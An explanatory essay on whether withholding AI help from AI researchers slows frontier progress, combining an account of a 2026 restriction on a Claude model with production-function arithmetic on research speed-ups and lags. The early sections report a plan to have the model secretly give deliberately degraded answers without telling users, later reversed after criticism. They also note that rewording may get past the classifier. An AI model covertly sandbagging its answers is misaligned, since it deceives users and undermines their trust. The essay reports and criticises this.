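# Would withholding AI assistance from AI researchers slow frontier AI progress?

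## What is withheld, from whom, and what counts as slower

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now help build their successors by writing and debugging training code, preparing data, and launching and monitoring experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that its staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 across research, model training and security, in some settings with no human operator.

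Withholding means that whoever controls an AI model refuses or weakens its help with AI research, for some users or for everyone. Some advocates want withholding in order to keep competitors or foreign states behind. Others hope to slow the whole field while safety work catches up, which requires slowing progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. If withholding doesn't slow that progress, it changes only who is ahead and who is behind.

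### The Fable 5 restriction

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which went to selected partners with some safeguards lifted. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, a document describing safety testing that accompanied the release, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Its three examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares and feeds data to a model in the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads one training run over many chips), and the design of machine-learning accelerators (the chips themselves).

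Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but the programmer Simon Willison had quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). In that version, the restriction was to work differently from the ones on biology and cybersecurity. When a biologist's request set off a safeguard, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the biologist was told of the switch. An engineer asking about training infrastructure would get a deliberately worse answer from Fable 5 itself, without being told. Anthropic named three ways it could do this: altering the prompt before the model read it; using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction; or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a light retraining that changes only a small set of weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by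 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes more of the passage, including a statement that Anthropic expected almost no other change in the model's behavior.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect was negligible for most customers, but for those organizations it depends on how heavily they used Claude. If they used it no more than the average customer, roughly 30% of their traffic would be affected. If they used it a hundred times as heavily, the share would be 0.3%. Anthropic gave no figure to show which case is closer, and neither share would measure how much research depended on the affected requests.

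Critics protested within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, objected to the concentration of such capabilities itself, arguing that it slows science, including medical research that relies on AI methods. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, raised the concern that academics might no longer be able to benchmark the model properly or use it for research in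 the public interest.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert also asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier, an automated check that flags requests, and openly send the flagged ones to a weaker model, as it did in biology. On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would do this, sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and showing users each time it happened. The company apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

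*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe one they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic said a hidden one could be released sooner and target requests more narrowly, with few false positives. If that is right, the visible version probably catches more requests than the hidden one did. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) gives no new estimate of the share of traffic affected, so the 0.03% figure describes a version of the policy that lasted about two days.

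Willison wanted the whole category of refusals removed, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some were commercial. He thought the serious mistake was secrecy.

The switch to a visible fallback affects speed as well as trust. An engineer who knows that a request has gone to a weaker model can use another company's model or do the work by hand. If the answer is quietly made worse instead, the engineer may build on it and discover the fault weeks later, if at all. Hidden weakening could therefore slow the engineer down more than a refusal would, so Anthropic probably made its restriction milder as well as more honest by making the fallback visible.

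The restriction has continued past the summer. Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the successor model Fable 5.1, lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernel development for "certain non-standard chips" as examples of restricted work. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, and a well-written one can get far more work out of the same hardware. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but Anthropic may still restrict them, since the list is only illustrative.

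The classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a stray document can trigger a block. In the apps, a blocked conversation moves to an Opus model unless the user has turned switching off. Programmers who use Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, and Anthropic's developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a separate refusal category. Vetted biologists can get fuller access through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and the company planned the same for security specialists. The support page lists no such program for AI developers.

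The restriction also extends beyond the Fable line. Anthropic noted when publishing benchmark results for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, that Opus 5 had completed the frontier LLM development tasks on which safeguards had intervened. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the affected requests in general as a narrow, higher-risk set.

Anthropic says the safeguards do not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. A researcher can still ask Fable 5 to analyze an experiment or write an ordinary training script, unless the classifier flags the request as frontier development. The Fable 5 case is therefore much narrower than a general refusal to help with AI research.

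### Why Anthropic aimed at other developers

In the system card, Anthropic gave the risk of "accelerating the overall pace of AI development" as its motive and said it was unsure how severe that risk was. The passage it cited from the February risk report describes a more specific concern, that Anthropic might help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic wrote that rivals could train their models on Claude's answers (distillation), benefit from leaks, or infer from Claude's behavior how Anthropic had improved it. Its commercial success could also draw more investment and computer chips into the industry.

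That list did not include a rival's engineers using Claude as a colleague. That concern first appeared in the June card, whose original text justified the restriction by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic also had not concluded that a slower field would be safer. In February it set out considerations on both sides. Slower progress leaves more time to study risky systems before they become dangerous, and to regulate them. But faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and might produce advanced AI before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that any further acceleration would be extremely abrupt.

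*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another reason, which a spokesperson gave after the protests. Anthropic did not want Claude to erode the lead that the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and in the software that runs them at full potential, for instance by optimizing chips that adversaries had developed. The later mention of kernels for non-standard chips fits this motive well.

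Both reasons concern relative position, so the policy succeeds when less careful developers or hostile states fall further behind, even if the most advanced systems improve as fast as ever.

### A rival's speed and the frontier's speed

In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic kept its best model for its own research and denied it to others doing the same work. He argued that if the danger is recursive self-improvement, in which models speed up the making of better models, then the frontier advances when the organization with the top-ranked model uses it for research. That organization should therefore agree not to use its model for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. Others could then catch up, power would spread, and "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance." Under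 Anthropic's policy, he argued, the frontier keeps advancing and the gap behind it widens. Howard does not personally want a slowdown, and his argument is about what a company should do if it says it wants one.

A little notation helps to separate the sound part from the overstatement. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the capability of each developer's best system at a given moment. The frontier is the largest of these numbers:

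F = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, …)

Withholding a model from developers who trail the leader lowers their numbers and leaves the leader's unchanged. F does not change as long as the leader would have stayed ahead anyway. This is a strong argument against the claim that denying rivals the model slows "the overall pace".

The "by definition" claim in Howard's own proposal is weaker. His rule might slow the frontier considerably, but it would not stop it. A leader barred from using its best model would still have its staff, chips and older models, so it would keep improving, but more slowly. Meanwhile, a follower with full access to the top model might overtake the leader. F would then rise, and the duty to abstain would pass to the new leader.

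Denying AI assistance to the leader's rivals could still slow the frontier in three ways. One of those rivals might otherwise have taken the lead. The leader may also depend on ideas that others publish, so a slower field would leave it fewer to borrow. Or the leader may be racing only because someone is close behind, and would slow down once its rivals fell back. Anthropic's conduct in the months after June gives no sign of slowing down for this reason. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, did not plan to release it, and was not slowing development broadly. Two months at one company cannot show how a leader with a longer head start would behave, but they do show how far the frontier can get ahead of the models the public can buy, and so ahead of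 any restriction on those models.

### Three policies

One company can withhold AI assistance from its rivals, as Anthropic has done. Its own researchers can still use the model, so the direct effect is on how fast other developers work. Because the classifier screens requests by their content rather than by who sends them, it also affects people who aren't rivals, such as a university group studying how to train models across many chips. A determined competitor may be able to get past it by rewording requests.

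A government can withhold AI assistance from foreigners, as the US Commerce Department did when it cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 12 to June 30, 2026, according to the newsletter roo. If the leading developers are domestic and keep their access, this should not directly slow frontier progress. But a rule based on nationality, unlike one based on country, can also cut off foreign researchers who work inside the leading laboratories.

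Every developer could deny AI assistance to its own researchers. This policy most directly tests whether withholding slows frontier progress, because the people who set the frontier lose the help and no developer is exempt and free to pull ahead. Howard's proposal is a partial version that binds only the leader. A ban on internal use is also the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot easily see which model a company's own engineers are using, especially if the company has never released it. By contrast, customers noticed the Fable 5 restriction within hours because they could read about it and run into it.

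Evidence about one of these policies can't be assumed to apply to another. A laboratory that loses access to a competitor's model but keeps its own may slow down very little. If every laboratory gave up its best model at once, progress could slow substantially even if their ranking stayed the same.

### The inputs to AI research

How much losing a model matters depends on what else goes into research. People supply ideas, judgment and ordinary engineering. AI labor is the work models do in place of people or alongside them, from fixing a bug to running a whole study. Computing power comes in two forms. Experiment compute is what researchers use to try out ideas, usually on smaller models. Training compute is what they use for the run that produces a finished model. Data includes the text, images and recorded solutions that models learn from. Every new project also draws on the stock of existing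 ideas, published or secret.

Withholding AI assistance directly reduces AI labor and at first leaves the other inputs unchanged, but it can indirectly reduce usable compute later. Faster kernels and better distributed training let the same chips do more useful work, so a developer that loses AI help with these tasks could get less from the chips it owns. Both are among the tasks that Anthropic chose to restrict.

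Research turns these inputs into better systems partly through algorithmic progress, which means improving methods so that the same capability needs less training compute. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, algorithmic progress over the year was a factor of two. More training compute can also raise capability without better methods, so a developer short of AI labor may still advance by building larger data centers. A slowdown in algorithmic progress therefore need not slow capabilities equally.

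Two measures of AI's contribution are easy to confuse. Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. The overall speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI assistance than without it, counting all inputs. The overall speed-up is usually smaller, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to finish.

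### The comparison that matters

Suppose a round of research takes ten days without AI, with six days of staff work and four days of waiting for the computers. If a strong model speeds up the staff work threefold, that work takes two days. The wait is still four days, so the round takes six. Serial labor acceleration is 3, but the whole round is only about 1.7 times as fast (10/6).

If someone now withholds the strong model, the researchers switch to the fallback model, the best one they can still use. Suppose the fallback doubles the speed of staff work. A round then takes three days of work and four of waiting, or seven in all. Withholding the strong model has lengthened the round from six days to seven, or by about 17%. Comparing the strong model with no AI at all, where a round takes ten days, would have given 67%.

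The lag is how much later, in calendar time, a developer reaches a capability because it was denied a model. In this example, the lag for a capability that takes thirty rounds is 30 days, but it would be 120 days if the researchers had lost AI altogether. The numbers are made up, but in general the effect of withholding is the difference between the withheld model and the fallback model, not between AI and no AI.

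The alternatives to a withheld model depend on who is denied it. A small company that loses Fable 5's help with accelerator design can use Opus 4.8 or the best model that another firm sells. A rival laboratory may have an unreleased model of its own, and if that model is as good as the one withheld, the laboratory loses almost nothing. If every developer denied its own researchers, they might still have last year's models, or none if the ban covered older models too.

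The fallback model also improves over time. At the launch of Fable 5, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that the new model performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models, though benchmark points do not translate directly into days of research. On one benchmark of coding and knowledge work, roo gives 18.7% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Fable 5 and 43.3% for Opus 5, which was available by September. Anthropic also used Opus 5 as the fallback for frontier-development tasks it withheld from Opus 5.5. By this one measure, a developer relying on that fallback had a better model than the one it was refused in June, but was still behind because the best available model had improved too. Any estimate of how much withholding slows research should therefore specify a date as well as the two models being compared.

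## How much progress is lost when one research input is cut

Economists use production functions, formulas that relate output to the amount of each input, to work out how much a producer loses when one input is cut and the others stay the same. For AI research, the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, and the two main inputs are experiment compute and research labor, which includes both staff and the models that help them. Withholding AI assistance reduces research labor, so the size of the loss depends on how well compute can substitute for it.

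In the formulas below, L is serial labor acceleration, E is experiment compute, and Y is the speed of algorithmic progress. All three are measured relative to a laboratory that uses no AI, where each equals 1. If AI helps a laboratory's staff as much as working twice as fast would, L = 2.

### Three production functions

The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = L^a × E^(1−a)

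The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of progress with respect to labor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. If a = 0.5, then 1% more labor produces about 0.5% more progress. Each doubling of labor alone multiplies progress by the square root of 2, or about 1.41, while doubling both inputs doubles progress.

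Under this formula a laboratory can reach any speed it likes by adding labor, however few chips it has. That is hard to believe at the extremes, since a million researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting for it. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, has an extra parameter for this:

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to labor, a laboratory that produces the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of labor to chips by σ percent. Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares strong complements to left and right shoes and close substitutes to butter and margarine. When σ is above 1, abundant labor can replace compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form.

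If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ approaches zero as L grows. If E stays at 1, progress therefore has a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ), however good or numerous the researchers become.

The extreme case is σ = 0, which economists call the Leontief function:

Y = min(L, E)

Progress equals whichever input is smaller. If a laboratory's staff work three times as fast but it has no more chips than before, it makes no extra progress.

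### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put numbers on the Cobb-Douglas version in April 2026. The formula comes from an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about an unreleased model:

algorithmic progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

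Greenblatt assumes that if all staff worked X times faster and had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times faster, so the exponents add up to 1. The formula describes the speed of progress at a given moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and about one third to larger training runs, which go ahead at the same rate whether or not AI helps the researchers. So:

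overall speed-up = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

A serial labor acceleration of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.75 times as fast. To double the pace of overall AI progress, a company would need a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3.

All of these constants are judgments. Greenblatt calls exponents of 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", says the same of the reverse, and says the choice makes a large difference to the result. Doubling the overall pace would require a 3.7-fold acceleration with the first pair and a 21-fold acceleration with the second. By Greenblatt's account, the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that around eightfold is needed. Anthropic wrote that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which might mean 40-fold, and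 Greenblatt was very skeptical of that. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

### An illustrative calculation

Kwa derived a serial labor acceleration of 2.83 from the growth in Anthropic's code output. Using Greenblatt's formula, Kwa calculates that a developer with that acceleration would make algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa stops there, but including the third of progress that comes from training compute lowers the overall speed-up to 1.51. What follows illustrates the arithmetic and does not forecast what any real developer would lose.

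If this developer loses all AI help, its overall pace falls 34%, from 1.51 to 1. A year's worth of progress then takes a little over 18 months.

Researchers denied a model would usually have another to fall back on. If the fallback gives a serial labor acceleration of 2.0, algorithmic progress runs at 1.46 times its unaided speed and overall progress at 1.31 times. Overall progress is then 14% slower than with the withheld model, so what would have taken a year takes just under 14 months. The fallback preserves well over half of the speedup that the withheld model would have provided.

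A restriction like the one on Fable 5 covers only some of the work. Suppose the covered tasks would take a tenth of staff time if nobody had AI, and the developer keeps the strong model for the rest. Suppose also that staff do their tasks one after another, so the times add up. If staff use the fallback for the covered tasks, the work takes 0.9/2.83 + 0.1/2.0 = 0.368 of the time it would take without AI. The serial labor acceleration is then 2.72, and overall progress is about 2% slower. If staff use no AI for the covered tasks, the work takes 0.9/2.83 + 0.1 = 0.418 of the unaided time, the acceleration is 2.39, and overall progress is about 7% slower.

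Using Greenblatt's other exponents changes these results less than changing the scope of the restriction does. Losing all AI help would reduce progress by 42% with the labor-heavy pair and 20% with the compute-heavy pair. If algorithms accounted for only half of AI progress, the original 34% loss would become 28%. But if researchers had to use a fallback on a tenth of their work, instead of losing all AI help, the loss would fall from 34% to 2%. Predicting a restriction's effect therefore depends more on knowing what it covers and what researchers would use instead than on choosing the right exponents.

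These percentages apply to the developer that loses the model, and to the frontier only if that developer leads or every developer loses its model at once.

### When compute is the bottleneck

Cobb-Douglas is a generous assumption about how far labor can replace chips. With σ = 0.5 and Greenblatt's exponents kept as weights, ρ is −1 and the CES formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/E)

At a serial labor acceleration of 2.83, algorithmic progress is now 1.55 times as fast instead of 1.77. However much serial labor accelerates, algorithmic progress can never be more than 1/0.45, or about 2.22, times as fast.

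This version describes a round of research in which staff work takes 55% of the time, waiting for experiments takes 45%, and AI shortens only the staff work. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law from computer science. As the LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* explains, if a fraction f of the work cannot go any faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole at most 1/f times as fast. In the earlier example of a ten-day round with four days of waiting, f is 0.4, so even instant staff work could make the round only 2.5 times as fast.

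When σ is close to 0, the developer's extra labor is useless without extra chips. Algorithmic progress stays at 1 with or without AI, so withholding AI assistance doesn't slow it.

| Assumption | Overall speed-up with the model | Loss with no AI at all | Loss with fallback on all work | Loss with no AI on a tenth | Loss with fallback on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.71 | 42% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
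| Exponents 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.51 | 34% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Exponents 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.24 | 20% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| σ = 0.5, weights 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.37 | 27% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| σ near 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The more compute limits progress, the less withholding AI assistance would slow it. A laboratory that is short of chips gains little from AI assistance, so losing that assistance would slow it only a little. Anyone who argues that scarce compute will keep AI from speeding up its own development much should therefore also expect little from withholding. Withholding can slow progress a lot only if AI is already speeding up research a lot.

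The value of σ for AI research is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, instead calculates how fast progress could get with unlimited researchers and today's compute. If labor and compute have equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times today's speed when σ is 0.5, 4 times when σ is about 0.67, and 32 times when σ is about 0.83. The note treats a ceiling below 10 times as implausible because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the software. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. On these grounds, the note puts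 σ most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

That argument is about what would happen if research labor grew by several orders of magnitude. Even then, according to Forethought, the exact value of σ within that range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. At a serial labor acceleration of 2.83, the gain in algorithmic progress is 1.73 with σ at 0.83 and 1.77 under Cobb-Douglas, so the choice hardly matters. If Forethought is right about the range, Greenblatt's simpler formula is good enough for judging what a developer would lose today.

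Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland offer another test in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*. They describe an AI company with as much compute as today's laboratories but fewer researchers, who have much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less algorithmic progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more.

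The thought experiment is a good argument against the claim that labor does not matter. It is weaker evidence about gains, because losing a complementary input can reduce progress much more than adding extra increases it. With σ at 0.5, staff who worked ten times slower than unaided people would cut algorithmic progress to about a sixth, while staff who worked ten times faster would only about double it. The second comparison is the relevant one, because withholding AI assistance would slow a laboratory's staff from their faster, assisted speed toward their unaided speed.

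### Weak links among research tasks

Research can be held up by particular kinds of labor as well as by compute. A laboratory that writes code very quickly may still be slow at deciding what to try. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the CES function, with σ below 1, to the tasks that produce new ideas, some done by machines and the rest by researchers. As machines become more plentiful, adding more stops helping, and the number of researchers limits progress.

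They connect this with the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones grow. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the limiting case, in which a process has infinite output of every task except one and its total output equals the output of that one task.

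Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to research. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarizes Jones's work, notes that a computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. It also notes that software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would give the economy only a limited boost. The reasoning about tasks still applies to an AI laboratory, but the economy-wide numbers don't, because a laboratory doesn't need land or farm machinery and software is a far larger part of its work.

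It implies that losing a model slows research only slightly if the model was used for tasks that AI has already made very fast. Suppose a task once took 10% of staff time and the withheld model does it a hundred times faster, while AI doesn't help with the other 90%. If the fallback is only ten times faster than a person, the task takes ten times as long as it did with the withheld model, but the whole job takes only about 1% longer.

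Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the technology itself. Suppose a system runs two algorithms, its total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI helps improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the algorithms' efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. When both start at 1, A is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in the second algorithm raises A to 0.91, but unlimited further improvement in it can add only another 10%. A developer that lost AI help with the second algorithm at that point would lose very little progress.

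In the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one reader argued that widening the tightest bottleneck fourfold speeds up work only as far as the next-tightest allows, so most employees could feel more than four times as fast while the company barely sped up. Another replied that the company would presumably move resources to the new bottleneck. By the same reasoning, withholding AI assistance from a task with slack would not slow research until that task became the slowest, and managers could then move people onto it.

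Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, separates how well machines do their tasks from how many tasks they do. With σ at 0.5 and machines accounting for a third of research spending, infinitely good machines at the tasks they already do would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. If AI did only half of those tasks and equipment such as microscopes did the rest, infinitely good AI would multiply it by 1.44. The effect would be much larger if machines also took over human tasks. Infinitely good machines would multiply the rate of progress by 4 if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, and by 225 if they took over 90%.

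So it matters whether a restriction leaves a laboratory with a weaker model for a task or with none. The task stays automated if a weaker model can still do it, but if no model is available, people have to do it and have less time for other work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI research, using a σ of 0.61 between tasks. In its model, the tasks that only humans can do cap research output, however much AI labor there is. If AI can do half the tasks, the cap is about 6 times what the human staff would produce alone. The cap rises to about 62 times if AI can do 80% of tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Taking a tenth of all tasks away from AI would therefore lower the cap by about 83% if AI could otherwise do 90% of them, but by only about 37% if it could do 50%. Actual losses would be smaller, because a laboratory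 would approach these caps only with vast amounts of AI labor and the model omits experiment compute.

### Could one indispensable task reverse the conclusion?

If every research input is essential, cutting one might stop progress entirely, so a narrow restriction could do a great deal of damage. Charles Jones observes that damaging one link in a chain can do great harm, though his example is an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In Benjamin Jones's mathematical version, zero output on any one task means zero output overall when σ is 1 or less.

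Withholding AI does not normally stop work on a task, however. In Benjamin Jones's model, people can do every research task, so a laboratory that loses its AI goes back to human speed on the denied task. This is the case above with no AI on a tenth of the work, which reduced progress by 7%. Research would stop only if it required a task that neither the staff nor any model still available to them could do. Developers built frontier language models before AI could help much with the work, so few of today's tasks are likely to be of that kind. That could change if the systems grow too complicated for people to maintain unaided, or if engineers lose the skills they no longer practice.

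The objection gets stronger as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose AI made staff 20 times faster on every task, and a developer then lost it completely on a tenth of the work. That tenth would take up more than two thirds of staff time, and serial labor acceleration would fall from 20 to 6.9. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be 40% slower, compared with 7% for the same restriction at an acceleration of 2.83. A narrow refusal that causes little delay today could therefore cause a serious one in a highly automated laboratory. But a fallback would prevent nearly all of the slowdown. If it made staff 14 times faster on that tenth, which is about 70% of the full speedup, just as 2.0 is about 70% of 2.83, progress would be about 2% slower, as before.

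Scarce compute weakens this effect too. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 0.5, the loss falls from 40% to 8%, because a laboratory with such fast staff was already spending most of its time waiting for experiments. The conclusion holds even when the task is indispensable, as long as withholding removes only labor.

A tighter compute bottleneck makes withholding more effective, rather than less, when the denied task determines how much work the chips can do, as with the distributed training and kernel development that Anthropic restricts. Suppose losing AI help with such work leaves a laboratory with 10% less usable experiment compute, while its staff remain 2.83 times as fast at everything else. Algorithmic progress falls by about 5% under Greenblatt's formula, by 7% with σ at 0.5 and by the full 10% with σ near 0. The hardware's maximum speed limits the damage.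 As Cunningham and colleagues point out, if kernels already run at 50% efficiency, AI help can at most double it.

A laboratory can also be short of labor instead of chips. The claim that withholding achieves nothing when σ is near 0 holds only if the laboratory has no more compute than its unaided staff could use. If it has since bought 2.83 times as much, to keep up with staff who work 2.83 times faster with AI, then losing the AI with no fallback would leave many of the chips idle. The harder it is to replace labor with compute, the more progress the laboratory loses. Algorithmic progress falls by 44% under Greenblatt's formula, by 50% with σ at 0.5 and by 65% with σ near 0.

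## Whether the loss grows or fades over time

A developer that runs 14% slower for a year ends it about seven weeks behind. If it ran 14% slower for ten years and the delay simply added up, it would end well over a year behind. The true delay could be much shorter, because research effort in AI is growing so fast that the developer would soon make up the effort it lost. It could also be longer, because AI models help build their successors, and a developer with weaker models may then build weaker successors.

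### A one-off loss of effort

In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of economic growth that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. New ideas come from research effort, and they get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. By one simple measure A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, since the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by that factor. In its simplest form the model is:

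growth rate of A = R / A^β

R is research effort, including the help staff get from AI, and β is a positive number that sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement, so progress stays steady only if effort keeps growing.

Suppose effort grows at a constant rate g, so that R(t) = R₀ × e^(gt), and a restriction then divides it by k for good. Because effort is growing, the developer now has exactly the effort it would have had a little earlier:

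R(t) / k = R(t − ln(k)/g)

In the long run it follows the same path as before, only later. Its algorithms never fall further behind than:

lag = ln(k) / g

The limit depends on how much effort the developer loses and how fast effort grows. The exponent β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, drops out.

In the earlier example, where AI made staff 2.83 times as fast, k is 1.77 if the developer loses all AI help and 1.21 if it has a fallback model. For growth in effort, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that global AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year (g = 0.92) gives these lags in algorithmic progress:

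| Restriction | k | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 1.77 | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 7.5 months |
| Fallback on all work | 1.21 | 1.4 months | 2.1 months | 2.5 months |
| No AI on a tenth of the work | 1.10 | 22 days | 31 days | 37 days |
| Fallback on a tenth of the work | 1.02 | 5 days | 7 days | 9 days |

These figures come from applying the lag formula to the earlier example, and no published study gives them. The calculation assumes that staff and chips grow 2.5-fold a year with or without AI help, that k never changes, and that halving effort halves the rate of progress. It leaves out anything the developer learns from others and any effect its own models have on its research.

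The limit on the lag depends heavily on how fast effort grows. For a developer with no AI, the limit would be 9.9 months if effort only doubled each year and 6.2 months if it tripled. When researchers duplicate each other's work, extra staff add less and the lags get longer. If effort stopped growing, the lag would grow without limit, because a developer with k times less effort would take k times as long over every further step.

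Capabilities fall behind less than algorithms do because larger training runs still go ahead. If those runs keep supplying a third of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, the limits shrink by a third, to 5 months with no AI, about 7 weeks with a fallback, and 6 days with a fallback on a tenth of the work.

Reducing an input's growth rate delays progress much more than reducing its level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. A developer whose compute growth was halved would be one year behind after two years and two years behind after four, and the delay would keep growing.

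The loss keeps growing if the withheld model improves and the fallback doesn't. If the withheld model's help to staff doubles every year while the fallback stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that effort grows about 3.7-fold a year at other developers but only 2.5-fold at the denied developer. The denied developer's algorithms then fall behind by roughly another three and a half months each year. If the fallback improves at the same rate as the withheld model, k and the limit stay constant. Anthropic's practice so far looks more like the second case, since it moved its fallback for frontier-development requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 within months.

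*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) similarly distinguishes two rules for a laboratory's own research. Under a deployment lag, staff must use models that are a set number of months old, so their tools keep getting better. Under a freeze, they can never use a model above a fixed level of capability. By the arithmetic above, a lag delays progress by a limited amount as long as AI's help grows steadily, while a freeze delays it by more every year.

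### When the loss feeds on itself

Better algorithms make better models, and better models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition for it is a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better models) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

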